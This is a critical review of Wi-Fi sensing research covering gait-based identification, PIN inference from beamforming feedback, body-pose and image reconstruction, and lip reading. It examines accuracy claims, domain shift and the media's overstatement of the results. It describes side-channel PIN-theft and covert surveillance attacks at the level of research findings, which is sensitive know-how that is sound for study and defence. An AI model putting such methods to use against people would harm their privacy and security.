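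It is unclear what changed between visits. People wore different clothes, and the laboratory may have changed slightly, but the study didn't separate these causes. The researchers expect some improvement, but leave open whether better models would fix the problem or whether the Wi-Fi data contain nothing stable enough to find. Telling four household members apart is also much easier than telling 199 people apart, but the study didn't test small groups across visits.

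In another of the paper's experiments, accuracy dropped for new people, as it did in the activity studies described earlier. BFId learned to tell four of the walking styles apart, and it was 65% to 82% accurate with BFI when the training and test data came from the same people. For people it hadn't trained on, accuracy was 34% to 39%, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Several walkers, and people not on the list

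All the BFId participants walked alone. Custance, Khan and Parkinson (2026), in *Why Commodity WiFi Sensors Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification*, used low-cost Wi-Fi sensors to record ten participants walking alone or in groups of up to five. The researchers tried six methods of splitting the combined signal into separate sources before trying to identify anyone. Overall accuracy was between 39% and 56%.

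Because six different methods all did poorly, Custance and colleagues attribute the results more to the measurements than to the methods. Their sensors recorded signal strength on each subcarrier but not phase, and the researchers say better equipment could do more. Earlier work with antenna arrays reported high accuracy for two or three walkers, though accuracy fell when they walked close together.

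BFId is also a closed-set classifier, so it would identify any passer-by as somebody in its training data. In covert surveillance of a public place, nearly everyone would be a stranger to the system, and the researchers acknowledge that their design can't measure how it handles strangers.

Custance and colleagues describe a recent system that did attempt this, with 25 people and one walker at a time. It identified known people with up to 97.9% accuracy. When it had to decide whether a walker really was a given person, its equal error rate was 10.8%. This is the error rate at the setting where the system wrongly accepts impostors exactly as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. Suppose an observer used that setting to look for one person among 1,000 passers-by. The system would flag about

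$$999 \times 0.108 \approx 108$$

wrong people, and would have an 89% chance of flagging the right one.

*SoK: Security Evaluation of Wi-Fi CSI Biometrics* (Braga, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of systems that use Wi-Fi to authenticate users. It finds that most studies report average accuracy, but few report rates of false acceptance and false rejection. Few consider who might attack the system and how, for example by replaying an old signal. The review's own experiment used palms held 5 cm above an antenna, so its results don't apply to gait.

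The criticism of averages still applies to BFId. The main BFI test involved about 1,260 walks, so 99.5% accuracy means roughly six mistakes. These could be spread over six people, or nearly all could involve one person whom the system can hardly recognise. The average would be the same in both cases. Braga and colleagues recommend reporting error rates for each user.

### How the result was reported

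The most misleading claim originated in KIT's press release, *The Spy Who Came in from the WiFi* (2025), which says the team achieved "almost 100% accuracy – independently of the perspective or their gait". That is defensible for BFI if the reader knows that each viewpoint had its own training data, but the release doesn't mention this. Dumé (2025) repeated in *Is your WiFi spying on you?* that the recording angle made no difference.

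A second wave of coverage came in August 2026. TechRadar's *Your Wi-Fi router could identify you without a camera, phone, or permission* put the accuracy at nearly 100%. New Atlas' *Ordinary Wi-Fi can identify people with nearly 100% accuracy* also called the method "more reliable identification than a camera". The 2025 paper did not test cameras, and in the later comparison cameras did slightly better within a visit and far better across visits. New Atlas correctly explains that the system needs reference recordings of a person before it can recognise them.

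BFId outputs a name from a list, not a map, although Prada (2026) wrote in *Your Wi-Fi Could Be Helping Someone Track You Without You Knowing* that researchers could also map people's surroundings. The press release makes this mistake easy to make by comparing the method to a camera. Only 161 people had usable BFI, although Tom's Hardware's *Researchers identify people through ordinary Wi-Fi routers with 99.5% accuracy* says that BFI and CSI were compared on the same 170 people.

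*MultiGait* appeared in September. On 29 November, a science news site republished KIT's text, credited to the university's press officer, as *Even With Your Phone Turned Off, WiFi Can Still Identify You* (Könemann, 2026). The full headline includes the phrase "near-perfect accuracy", although more than two months earlier the same laboratory had reported about 1% accuracy on a visit not used in training.

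Other groups can check the original result because KIT offers the recordings on request for non-commercial research through its *BFId Dataset* page. So far the main follow-up has come from the same team, and *MultiGait* describes BFId as the only existing system that identifies people from BFI.

### Harm without a name

BFId doesn't identify people by name unless somebody supplies the names. Todt and colleagues argue that recognising an unnamed person again is already a harm, because it links a compromising activity to an innocent one. In their example, an oppressive state records people through a café's Wi-Fi as they walk to a protest. Later, without needing to know who they are, its militia waits for the same people to pass the café on an ordinary walk.

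The observer needs labelled recordings, and the paper suggests that a phone could supply the label. Someone who usually carries a phone but leaves it at home for a protest could then still be recognised. People who avoid streets with cameras would have no reason to avoid a café with a router, or to change how they behave there.

The authors concede that police and criminals have easier ways to follow people, such as hacking video doorbells, but reply that Wi-Fi is already everywhere and raises no suspicion. That seems right, and the argument about harm doesn't depend on any particular accuracy. But both the café and the phone examples require the system to recognise someone on a different day, which BFId failed to do when tested. Neither study tested gaps of a few hours, when a person might pass the same router twice in the same clothes. An observer can also store recordings, so a walk that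 no current model can match to a person might become identifiable later.

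## Inferring PINs from finger movements

In May 2026, Kortz and colleagues published PINsight, which tested how well a model can infer six-digit PINs from BFI when conditions differ from those in its training data. In a room not in the training data, the correct PIN was among the model's 100 best guesses about 88% of the time. This dropped to about 46% when the router was in a new position, even though the nearest position in the training data was only 15 cm away.

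### Why a PIN is the easiest fine-grained target

A phone's antennas sit just behind the screen, so a tap happens within a few centimetres of one end of the radio link. A finger's small movement there disturbs the signal far more than it would across a room.

The attacker also usually knows the keypad layout and PIN length in advance, because nearly all phones arrange the ten digits in the same way and services usually fix the length of their PINs. Letters are much harder to infer. One of the systems described below identified 88.9% of keys on a number pad but 40% on a phone's full keyboard.

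Finally, an attacker can be wrong a few times. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Password-Stealing without Hacking*, note that the Chinese payment service WeChat Pay freezes only after five wrong entries. Researchers usually assume many more attempts than that. Their standard measure is Top-100 accuracy, which depends on the probability $p_i(d)$ that the model gives to digit $d$ for tap number $i$. The score of a whole PIN is the product

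$$P(d_1 d_2 \dots d_6) = p_1(d_1)\times p_2(d_2)\times\dots\times p_6(d_6)$$

and Top-100 accuracy is the share of test entries in which the true PIN is among the 100 PINs with the highest scores. There are a million six-digit PINs, so 100 random guesses would succeed 0.01% of the time. A Top-100 accuracy of 88% is a serious leak, but it doesn't mean that an attacker could open 88% of phones, because most would lock long before the hundredth attempt.

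### Three attacks and what each assumed

*When CSI Meets Public WiFi* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2016) presented WindTalker. The victim had to join a free Wi-Fi hotspot that the attacker ran nearby. WindTalker then compared the CSI of each tap with labelled recordings of the ten digits, which the attacker had to obtain beforehand.

IBTimes UK's *Cybercriminals can steal all your passwords from thin air* reported that WindTalker detected six-digit passwords from a metre away with 68.3% accuracy, or 81.7% with more training examples for a particular phone. These may well be per-digit accuracies. If so, and errors are independent, WindTalker's first guess would get all six digits right about 10% of the time at the lower accuracy and 30% at the higher.

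*WINK* (Yang, He and Fang, 2022) needed no training recordings. It compared the taps within a single entry. In the four-digit PIN 2482, for example, the first and last taps produce similar signals, and only 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 of the 10,000 possible PINs have that pattern. The time between taps roughly indicates how far apart the keys are. WINK found over 52% of user-chosen six-digit PINs in fewer than 100 attempts. It assumed that the attacker had both a transmitter and a receiver near the victim, and that the victim typed with one finger on a known keypad. The experiments used software-defined radios, which are more common in laboratories than in homes.

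WiKI-Eve, built by Hu and colleagues, seemed to remove most of these conditions. Its attacker passively overhears BFI, so the victim can use any access point that requests it. The attacker still has to know which device belongs to the victim and when the victim is entering a PIN. Twenty people took part, using six phone models in six places, including a library, a cafeteria and a corridor. WiKI-Eve identified 88.9% of digits and had a Top-100 accuracy of 85% for six-digit PINs.

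Hu and colleagues then left one place, one person or one phone model out of the training data and tested on what they had left out. Top-100 accuracy stayed above 75% in every case. Moving the eavesdropper up to 10 metres from the victim made almost no difference, because BFI is digital and arrives intact. But average accuracy fell by about 23% as the victim's distance from the access point grew from 1 to 10 metres.

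The researchers also tried the attack on WeChat Pay. They tested 50 PINs entered on an iPhone in a conference room, and the correct PIN was among the first five guesses half the time. With only 50 trials, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%, but even 36% would be alarming.

Hu and colleagues gave two reasons why WiKI-Eve worked in new conditions. The first is that a finger changes how waves bend around the phone itself, which they argued the surroundings rarely affect. The second is adversarial training, in which another network is trained to detect whether two recordings of a digit come from the same context, while the main network learns features that make this difficult. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) repeated the claim that this training enables the model to "generalize effectively to new scenarios and devices".

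### Why a robot did the typing

Kortz and colleagues point out that an attack may succeed in a new room either because it works in new rooms generally or because that room happened to resemble an earlier one. The WiKI-Eve paper doesn't specify where the phones and routers stood or which way they faced, so readers can't tell how hard its tests were. The tests also changed only one factor at a time, whereas an attack on a stranger would usually involve a new person, phone and place together.

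People never press a key in exactly the same way twice, which makes it even harder to tell whether a drop in accuracy comes from the room or from the typing. The PINsight team asked a person to enter the same two PINs repeatedly in one place. The signals varied a good deal between entries, although the person was trying to be consistent.

A robotic arm solved this problem. It held an artificial hand of a kind that manufacturers use to test phone antennas. These hands affect radio waves much as real hands do. The signals were almost identical each time the arm repeated a PIN. When the researchers removed the hand and let the bare arm type, accuracy fell to 2.5%, so the model had relied mostly on the hand's effect on the signals rather than the arm's.

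The arm, phone and router stood on a shared wooden base, which the researchers carried from room to room. They combined 16 rooms with five router positions, three angles of a foil reflector and four Wi-Fi channels:

$$16 \times 5 \times 3 \times 4 = 960 \text{ domains}$$

The robot typed 180 PINs in each of 960 domains, for a total of 172,800 PINs and 1,036,800 digits. Further tests brought the number of domains to over a thousand.

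The count of 16 rooms includes three rooms twice, with the equipment in a different spot each time, so there were 13 physical rooms. They ranged from a server room of 3 square metres to a lecture room of 100. When the researchers held out one of the repeated rooms, the training data still included measurements from the same room with the equipment in the other spot. This probably inflated the average only a little, because the model also did well in most of the rooms that appear once.

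### Background changes and encoding changes

PINsight's main distinction, between background changes and encoding changes, uses the channel equation given earlier, $H(t) = H_d(t) + H_e(t) + H_h(t)$. A background change, such as a new room, alters only $H_e$, the routes that touch the surroundings but not the hand. An encoding change also alters $H_h$, the routes that touch the hand. For example, moving the router changes the path from hand to router, typing with the other hand changes the scattering, and switching to another Wi-Fi channel changes the wavelength, which affects the path both to and from the hand.

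Moving the router a few centimetres matters because the wavelength was only about 5.5 cm. A 1 cm move can shift the phase of a signal path by up to 65 degrees, and a 15 cm move can shift it by almost three full cycles. Paths from the hand reach the router from several directions, so each one's phase shifts by a different amount and the combined signal changes shape.

To measure this effect, the researchers held the artificial hand at 1,800 points over the phone and recorded how much the BFI changed at each point when the hand rose by 2 cm. This gave them a map of the phone's sensitivity to the hand. They then moved the router, repeated the measurements, and correlated the two maps. A correlation of 1 would mean the maps had the same pattern, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

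| Router moved by | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.95 |
| 5 cm | 0.56 |
| 15 cm | 0.13 |

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a finger's effect on the phone stays much the same wherever the attack takes place. A small change in the router's position alters the effect too much for that, though a change of room may not.

The PIN results show the same split. Top-100 accuracy averaged about 88% in held-out rooms and about 46% at held-out router positions, and no held-out position exceeded 60%. Changing the reflector's angle had about as little effect as changing the room. Accuracy on a new Wi-Fi channel was lower than in a new room but higher than at a new position, especially if the channel's frequency was close to one in the training data.

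Accuracy was only about 60% in the server room, while it was above 75% in every other room. Kortz and colleagues suggest that the server room's small size may be the reason. That would make sense physically, because the background and the encoding can be separated only approximately. Some waves bounce off both the hand and a wall, and in a room of 3 square metres those waves travel a short distance and arrive strongly, so changing rooms also changes the encoding.

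### From one digit to six

The paper also reports accuracy per digit for one example of each kind of change. It was 87% in one held-out room and 41% at one held-out router position. If errors on the six digits are independent, the chance that the model's first choice is right for all of them is

$$0.87^6 \approx 43\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.41^6 \approx 0.5\%$$

A model that identifies seven in every eight digits would thus still get most PINs wrong on the first guess. This assumes that errors are independent, which may be too pessimistic. If errors cluster, for instance because a poor recording spoils a whole entry, the same number of errors would leave more PINs entirely correct.

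Top-100 accuracy is much higher because the list has room for near misses. Exactly 54 PINs differ from the model's first guess in one digit, since there are six places and nine alternatives for each. At 87% per digit, the chance of at most one error is

$$0.87^6 + 6 \times 0.13 \times 0.87^5 \approx 82\%$$

which is already close to the 88% average for new rooms. An attacker who had only five guesses would do worse than that, though probably better than 43%.

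A model with 41% accuracy per digit could be part of a test that averaged 46% for whole PINs because the list had room for the model's second choices as well as its first. Two choices for each of six digits make only $2^6 = 64$ PINs. If the right digit was among the model's top two choices 88% of the time, the list would contain the right PIN $0.88^6 \approx 46\%$ of the time. The errors at the new router position were consistent with this, because the model mostly confused keys directly above and below each other. The phone was turned so that the columns of its keypad ran in the direction the router moved.

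### Farther from the training conditions

For the next tests, the researchers trained the model on all 960 domains and changed conditions that had been the same in all of them. All the training data came from one iPhone 13, 1.5 metres from the router.

| New condition | Top-100 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Router 2 m away | 30% |
| Router 3 m away | 18% |
| A second iPhone 13 | About 40% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra | About 70% |
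| Samsung Galaxy S23 | About 20% |
| Nine other phones | Under 10% each |

Nobody has explained why one Samsung phone did so much better than a second iPhone of the same model as the one used in training. The second iPhone's result is a particular problem for an attacker, who could buy the same model as the victim's phone and still find that the recordings didn't transfer well.

The model also failed when the router stood at a new angle to the phone or was turned in place. Accuracy was much higher at points between the five trained router positions, staying above 50% at all but one. The model had therefore learned patterns that held within that 60 cm stretch but not in the rest of the room.

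Cardboard or wood between the phone and the router slightly lowered the accuracy of PIN inference, and metal lowered it more. A person walking behind the router hardly affected accuracy, but one walking beside the phone reduced it substantially; the training data contained no such movement. Typing more than 10 mm away from the usual place also reduced accuracy, which is why Kortz and colleagues mention randomised keypads as a defence.

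All these figures come from a robot arm that typed in a single style with an artificial hand that never flexed, and the researchers gave the model the exact time of every tap. The robot took about 0.8 seconds per digit and the phone sent about 18 reports a second, so the model had about 14 reports for each digit. If a person typed three digits a second, it would have about six. Some other routers the team tried didn't request BFI at all, even with beamforming switched on.

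The robot moved at a constant speed, so the time between two taps also revealed the distance between the keys. When the researchers made every interval the same length, accuracy largely recovered in new rooms but stayed lower for encoding changes. Part of the 46% at new router positions therefore came from the robot's constant speed, which human typing lacks.

Kortz and colleagues conclude that the attack is a threat mainly where the devices stay in fixed positions, as at a shop's payment terminal. The danger does seem likely to be greatest there, but PINsight didn't test a payment terminal, and its accuracy figures don't include people's typing. Customers' hands and habits would vary, and the attacker would still need labelled recordings from the same arrangement of devices.

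### The dispute over WiKI-Eve

The PINsight team first tried to reproduce WiKI-Eve and couldn't. WiKI-Eve's public repository contained tools for reading BFI, but not the PIN recordings, the model's design or the trained model. Its training scripts used data on breathing, gestures and activities. The WiKI-Eve paper omits the network's layer sizes and doesn't explain how a report with thousands of values becomes the single line that the network receives. One of its graphs shows BFI amplitudes of up to 50, but an amplitude reconstructed from BFI can't exceed 1, so the paper probably leaves out a processing step.

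Even the description of the data is unclear. The paper says volunteers typed 1,500 passwords in total, but also that there were 5,000 of each length.

Kortz and colleagues asked the WiKI-Eve team for clarification and say they received no reply. They built the closest version they could from the published description, but its accuracy was low even in familiar conditions. All the main PINsight results come from a stronger version, which they call WiKI-Eve+.

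WiKI-Eve+ supports the original claim about new rooms. It averaged 88% there, above the 75% that Hu and colleagues gave as their minimum, so a new room alone is not much protection.

Kortz and colleagues trained WiKI-Eve+ with adversarial training, with two alternative methods that have the same aim, and with none of the three. Adversarial training did no better than ordinary training in new rooms or at new router positions, and one of the alternatives did worse. Adversarial training probably added nothing because a model trained on recordings from hundreds of domains already learns to disregard the background. Hu and colleagues had supported their claim about adversarial training with a plot in which the digits formed tidier clusters after it, but they hadn't reported the same model's accuracy without it. Kortz and colleagues' comparison applies only to WiKI-Eve+, because nobody outside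 the original team has been able to run WiKI-Eve itself.

The studies' results differ most on phones and distances missing from the training data, but the studies also trained their models differently. WiKI-Eve had a Top-100 accuracy above 76% on phone models it hadn't been trained on, while WiKI-Eve+ was below 10% on nine phones out of twelve, including at least four of the phone models in the original study. Hu and colleagues trained WiKI-Eve on five phone models and tested it on the sixth, whereas WiKI-Eve+ was trained on a single phone. Their volunteers also sat anywhere from 1 to 10 metres from the access point, so the training data may have covered many distances. The PINsight results show that training on one phone at one distance isn't enough, but they don't show how well a model would work if trained on the more varied recordings in the WiKI-Eve study.

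The test of router positions is better evidence, because the model was trained on four positions and tested on a fifth. However, all five were on one short line. Kortz and colleagues argue that a real attacker would do worse, since human typing adds variation that the robot removed. That is persuasive for their own model, but a model trained on people might rely on different features.

For these reasons PINsight doesn't prove that the WiKI-Eve figures are wrong, and Kortz and colleagues decline to judge them. But it shows that the published tests can't support the general claim, because a method could easily succeed in six loosely described places and still fail when the router moves by 15 cm. Other groups should be able to check the PINsight results too. The paper describes its recordings as public, but its reference list still gave their location as "to be announced".

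### MuKI-Fi and AirKey

In 2024, *MuKI-Fi* (Wang, Hu and colleagues) extended WiKI-Eve to several people typing at the same time. Each phone reports its own channel, and its owner's finger is much closer to it than anyone else's, so other people's taps cause little interference. With several people typing, MuKI-Fi identified 87.1% of digits and had a Top-100 accuracy of 81%. In a test with WeChat Pay, it found 19 of 40 PINs within its first five guesses.

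MuKI-Fi adds little independent evidence about new conditions. Many of the same researchers worked on both systems, and MuKI-Fi's figures for new places, people, phones, distances, typing speeds and PIN lengths match those for WiKI-Eve. The two papers also describe the volunteers and passwords in the same words, including the contradictory totals, so the tests probably share much of their data. Like the earlier study, MuKI-Fi left out one factor at a time and didn't move the router by known amounts.

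The newest system, *AirKey* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026), combines Wi-Fi with microphones. It uses the sound of the keys to find when each tap happened and CSI to judge which taps were alike. The attacker has to transmit, so the attack isn't passive. The attacker must also be close enough to hear the typing. Ten volunteers used nine laptops in two rooms, and practised their six-digit PINs until they could type them quickly from memory.

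From a single entry, AirKey found 19.4% of PINs within 100 guesses and 91.9% within 2,500. Since most systems lock after fewer than ten failed attempts, the paper calls the single-entry result a "constrained immediate threat". The abstract's claim that AirKey recovers PINs "within 6 attempts", however, comes from two case studies, in a McDonald's and an office, where the researchers combined several recorded entries of one PIN. They needed six guesses after three entries and two after five. Both studies used the same PIN, so they are closer to one example than to two.

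AirKey wasn't tested under shifts like those in PINsight either. Its accuracy within 2,500 guesses was 93.0% in a quiet seminar room and 90.9% in a noisier conference room, but the study didn't vary the devices' positions in a controlled way. The missing test matters less for AirKey than for WiKI-Eve, because AirKey compares the taps within one entry and doesn't depend on recordings from elsewhere. Moving a device between entries would therefore do little harm, though moving it during an entry might reduce accuracy.

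The same study offers some support for PINsight's main finding. Wu and colleagues tested two methods that do learn from earlier recordings. With training data from the same users and laptops, these methods found 96.9% and 92.8% of PINs within 2,500 guesses. For new users and laptops, they found 4.9% and 3.5%. The test changed users and laptops together, so it can't show which change mattered more.

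### One method, four scores

Four research teams have tested WINK, or their own version of it, on six-digit PINs. Their results differ so much that a Top-100 figure means little without the test conditions.

| Study | Typing | WINK's accuracy within 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | PINs that users chose | Over 52% |
| Hu and colleagues | 20 people, six places | 31% |
| Kortz and colleagues | Robot at constant speed, exact timing | About 40% |
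| Wu and colleagues | Practised, fast typing on laptops | 4.2% |

Typing speed probably explains much of the lowest score. WINK has to separate the taps before it can compare them, and in fast typing the disturbance from one tap hasn't faded when the next begins. Wu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies reported higher accuracy because their volunteers typed slowly and hadn't practised. In the WiKI-Eve study, people entered 0.5 to 2 digits a second, and even at those slow speeds, accuracy fell slightly as they typed faster.

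In the tests by Hu and colleagues, WINK's accuracy fell from 31% to below 18% when they held out a place or a person. This is hard to explain, because WINK doesn't train on earlier recordings, so holding some out shouldn't matter. The comparison between WINK and WindTalker also differs between studies. Hu and colleagues found WindTalker well ahead of WINK, at 54% in familiar conditions and just under 39% in new ones. In PINsight, WindTalker's accuracy was below 1% both in new rooms and at new router positions, while WINK did almost as well as WiKI-Eve+ when the router moved.

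## Body poses, images and speech: how much comes from the signal

A PIN attack produces a few digits from Wi-Fi measurements, while other systems turn the same kind of measurements into a moving skeleton, a map of the body's surface or a colour picture of a room. In *High-resolution efficient image generation from WiFi CSI*, Ramesh and Nishio (2025) made several different pictures from a single Wi-Fi measurement by changing the written description they gave with it. So some of what those pictures showed can't have come from the radio signal.

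### Learning from a camera

These systems need a camera during training but not afterward. Researchers film people while Wi-Fi devices record CSI, then pair each video frame with the CSI from the same moment. Existing software finds the joints or body outlines in the video, and the Wi-Fi model learns to predict them from CSI alone.

A skeleton here is a list of joint positions, for example 14 joints with three coordinates each. Training usually penalises the squared distance between the predicted and true positions. Under that rule the best possible model gives

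$$f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid x\,]$$

which is the average of all the training poses $y$ that go with the signal $x$. If the signal contains no trace of the left hand, the model puts the hand wherever left hands usually were in similar recordings. The skeleton has a left hand either way.

Suppose the hand is equally often in either of two places 40 cm apart, and the signal can't distinguish them. The model will place the hand midway, 20 cm from both. A generative model, which produces realistic examples instead of averages, would pick one of the two places. Its skeleton would look more natural, but the hand would be 40 cm off half the time. Its average squared error would be 800 cm², compared with 400 cm² for the midway guess.

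Liu and colleagues' argument about learned knowledge of bodies applies here too. A network that recognises the action can draw a suitable pose without finding each joint. The recordings covered six people in three classrooms, either walking or raising the left arm, the right arm or both. The average joint error (the distance between predicted and true positions) was 22 cm overall, 9 cm at the chest and about 48 cm at the wrists.

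Three of the four actions differ mainly in the arms, so the signal matters most at the wrists. The wrist of a 55 cm arm moves about 78 cm between hanging down and pointing sideways, so an error of 48 cm is large. The training and test data came from the same people and rooms, so the errors would probably be larger with other people and rooms.

### Body surfaces and skeletons

*DensePose From WiFi* (Geng, Huang and De la Torre, 2023) used recordings of eight people in 16 arrangements of an office and a classroom. For each video frame, the network received five CSI measurements, totalling 2,700 numbers. Each number summarises the whole room at one frequency for one pair of antennas, so none corresponds to a particular spot in the picture. The network expanded these numbers into an image-like grid of about 2.8 million numbers. It then used methods designed for photographs to divide each body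 into 24 regions and locate points on its surface.

The expansion can't add information about the room. If the 2,700 numbers are the same at two moments, the network draws the same body for both, even if the people were holding their hands differently.

Software that works on photographs labelled the body surfaces in the video, so nobody had to label them by hand. The Wi-Fi model also learned to imitate the internal features of a camera-based model. To score how well it found people, the researchers used average precision, which rewards finding everyone and penalises false detections. Out of 100, the Wi-Fi model scored 43.5 in familiar layouts and 27.3 in one it hadn't trained on. A camera-based model scored 84.7 and 60.6 respectively.

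The abstract calls the Wi-Fi model's performance "comparable" to that of image-based approaches, which is generous, though the camera-based model had an advantage because a very similar network had made the labels. The Wi-Fi model scored 87.2 in familiar layouts by a looser standard that only requires a predicted box to overlap the true one by half. It located people and their torsos fairly well but struggled with limbs. It often drew the wrong body parts for poses that were rare in training, as one would expect if it was filling in from examples.

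In *Person-in-WiFi 3D*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated three-dimensional skeletons for several people at once. Seven volunteers performed eight everyday actions in an office, a classroom and a corridor. The average joint error was 92 mm with one person present, 108 mm with two and 125 mm with three. The error was about 74 mm for the hips, and 182 and 203 mm for the two hands.

The test was easy. Each clip had 600 frames at 15 frames a second. The researchers trained the model on the first 550 frames and tested it on the last 50, so it had to draw the final 3.3 seconds of a recording after training on the preceding 37 seconds. They also discarded samples where the camera software had failed, including the four-person scenes.

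On their project page, Yan and colleagues say that a simple change to the model's final stage makes it output three-dimensional body surfaces, called meshes, instead of skeletons. *Person-in-WiFi 3D* (XJTU AIRS Lab, Xi'an Jiaotong University, 2026), a journal version, develops this into a single model for both skeletons and meshes. A mesh typically has thousands of points where the skeleton had 14, but the Wi-Fi measurements are no more detailed. Most of the extra points come from what the model has learned about human bodies.

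### When the room is new

*WiFi-JEPA* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same recordings more strictly, training on two of the three locations and testing on the third. Yan and colleagues' model had an average error of 626 mm in new locations, compared with 107 mm in familiar ones. The newer model's average error was 324 mm in new locations, ranging from 248 mm in the office to 428 mm in the classroom, and 94 mm in familiar ones.

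In the same study, Kim and colleagues first trained some models on simulated CSI, without pose labels, and then on the real recordings. Simulated balls and boxes bouncing around a room lowered the final error slightly, from 102 to 100 mm, while simulated human figures raised it to 110 mm. This early training seems to have taught the models how radio channels vary, and they probably learned about bodies from the camera labels.

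The error fell to 171 mm with labels for 10% of the data from the new location. But those labels come from a camera in the room, and an observer with a camera there has less need of Wi-Fi.

In *Breaking Coordinate Overfitting*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace much of the problem to the labels. A camera system gives joint positions in its own coordinates, while CSI depends on where the Wi-Fi devices are. If the devices never move during training, the model can learn one fixed conversion between the two, and that conversion fails when the devices move. The researchers recorded 21 people performing 18 actions in three rooms, and gave their own model the measured positions of the devices.

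| What was new in the test | Error of Yan and colleagues' model | Error of Jia and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 221 mm | 137 mm |
| Where the person stood | 253 mm | 145 mm |
| The person | 267 mm | 145 mm |
| The device layout | 649 mm | 170 mm |
| The room and device layout | 717 mm | 182 mm |

Moving the devices worsened the older model's results far more than changing the person did, much as a new router position worsened PIN inference. Knowing the device positions improves the results a lot, but getting them requires someone to place two printed checkerboards in the new room and photograph them, which a householder could easily do but a stranger outside could not.

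An error of this kind can mean either a badly drawn body or a well-drawn body in the wrong place. Hou and Ohtsuki (2026), in *RePos*, separate the two by writing each skeleton as

$$J_{\text{abs}} = J_{\text{rel}} + r$$

where $r$ is the position of the pelvis and $J_{\text{rel}}$ gives the other joints relative to it. They used MM-Fi, a public dataset of 40 people and 27 activities in four rooms, and held out each room in turn. The average joint error was 236 to 296 mm. When they moved, turned and resized each predicted skeleton to fit the true one as closely as possible, the remaining error was only 102 to 107 mm.

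Hou and Ohtsuki conclude that body structure carries over to new rooms and position does not. That is plausible, but the error of 102 to 107 mm doesn't measure how much of the structure came from the signal. People have similar proportions, and the activities were the same in every room. A model that always output the average training pose, without using the Wi-Fi signal, would also get much of the body right, so the reported error should be compared with that model's error. In the main tests, six quite different models all had errors between 99 and 122 mm by this measure, which would make sense if much of their accuracy came from general knowledge of ordinary bodies.

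### Pictures of a room

To generate a picture, the model must supply even more detail that is not in the signal. CSI2Image, published by Kato, Fukushima and colleagues in 2021, was one of the first systems to generate pictures directly from CSI. It used two networks trained against each other, one to generate 64-by-64-pixel pictures and the other to distinguish them from real photographs. According to Ramesh and Nishio, the system could classify objects and show where people were, but it did poorly with people in motion.

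Some later systems estimate the positions of a person's joints from CSI and use them to alter a stored picture. The Wi-Fi signal can affect the pose, but the face and clothes come from that picture.

Ramesh and Nishio's own system, LatentCSI, uses Stable Diffusion, a model already trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. It makes pictures by removing noise step by step, guided by a text description. Ramesh and Nishio trained only a small network, which converts the strength of the Wi-Fi signal at 1,992 subcarriers into the compressed form in which Stable Diffusion handles pictures. Stable Diffusion then produces a 512-by-512-pixel picture.

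In the first test, one person walked back and forth in a small room for 25 minutes. The second used MM-Fi recordings of two people raising or waving an arm in one room. Neither test included an unseen room or person, so they show only that the system can work with rooms and people it was trained on.

In the second test, a simpler network that predicted pixels directly had a slightly lower average pixel error than LatentCSI, 7.15 compared with 7.87. LatentCSI did much better on Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones, scoring 28 to the simpler network's 48 (lower is better). But this measure doesn't depend on whether each picture matches the moment it is meant to show, so a program that ignored the Wi-Fi and displayed real photographs of the room in random order could score very well.

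The researchers made those measurements without the text-guided stage that let them generate different pictures from the same CSI. They say LatentCSI does not preserve faces, fine textures or text, and they present this as a privacy advantage. It does protect the person in the room to some extent, but a viewer who didn't know how the system worked might take an invented face as evidence of who was there.

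They also warn that models trained directly on photographs can reproduce facial features. A model that had seen only one person in training might well generate that person's face when somebody else walked in.

### Why radar results don't carry over

Some impressive pictures of bodies come from radar, which differs from Wi-Fi in bandwidth and often in wavelength. Geng and colleagues describe a radar that Fadel Adib and others built in 2014. It used frequencies from 5.56 to 7.25 GHz, close to those of Wi-Fi, but swept across the whole range, a width of 1.69 GHz. By the formula given earlier, its distance resolution is

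$$\frac{c}{2B} = \frac{3\times10^{8}}{2\times1.69\times10^{9}} \approx 0.089\ \text{m}$$

which agrees with the 8.8 cm they report for it. A 40 MHz Wi-Fi channel gives 3.75 metres. The radar also needed special hardware to time its own reflections.

Millimetre-wave radar also has a much shorter wavelength, which Hou and Ohtsuki give as about 4 mm at 77 GHz, compared with about 6 cm for Wi-Fi at 5 GHz. A movement that lengthens the reflected path by 2 mm shifts the phase by roughly 180 degrees at 77 GHz but by only 12 degrees at 5 GHz. mmMesh, one such radar system, located points on the body's surface with an average error of 2.5 cm. However, these short waves pass poorly through objects, so mmMesh does not work well when something blocks the view.

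On their project page, Yan and colleagues describe their Wi-Fi errors of 9 to 13 cm as comparable to those of cameras and millimetre-wave radars. The error figure for mmMesh, a millimetre-wave radar system, doesn't support that, although the two systems used different recordings and measured different points.

### Words from lips and vibrations

*We Can Hear You with Wi-Fi!* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2014) describes WiHear, a system that recognized spoken words from lip and jaw movements rather than throat vibrations. It focused a radio beam on the speaker's mouth and matched changes in the signal to known mouth movements. Its accuracy averaged 91% when one person spoke up to six words, and was at most 74% with up to three people talking at once. All the words came from a predefined vocabulary of a few dozen.

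This is word classification, which is much easier than transcription. With a 30-word vocabulary, a random guess is right one time in 30 on average. To transcribe ordinary conversation, a system would have to find where each word begins and ends and choose among tens of thousands of words, including names absent from its training data. A new speaker or seat would also introduce the kind of domain shift that reduces accuracy in other fine-grained tasks.

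Lip movements don't determine the words either. "Pat", "bat" and "mat" look almost the same on the lips because they differ in the voice and nose. WiHear suggests using context, so that after "you" and "ride" the system could prefer "horse" to "house". This would probably get more sentences right, but the choice would be based on knowledge of English rather than on mouth movements.

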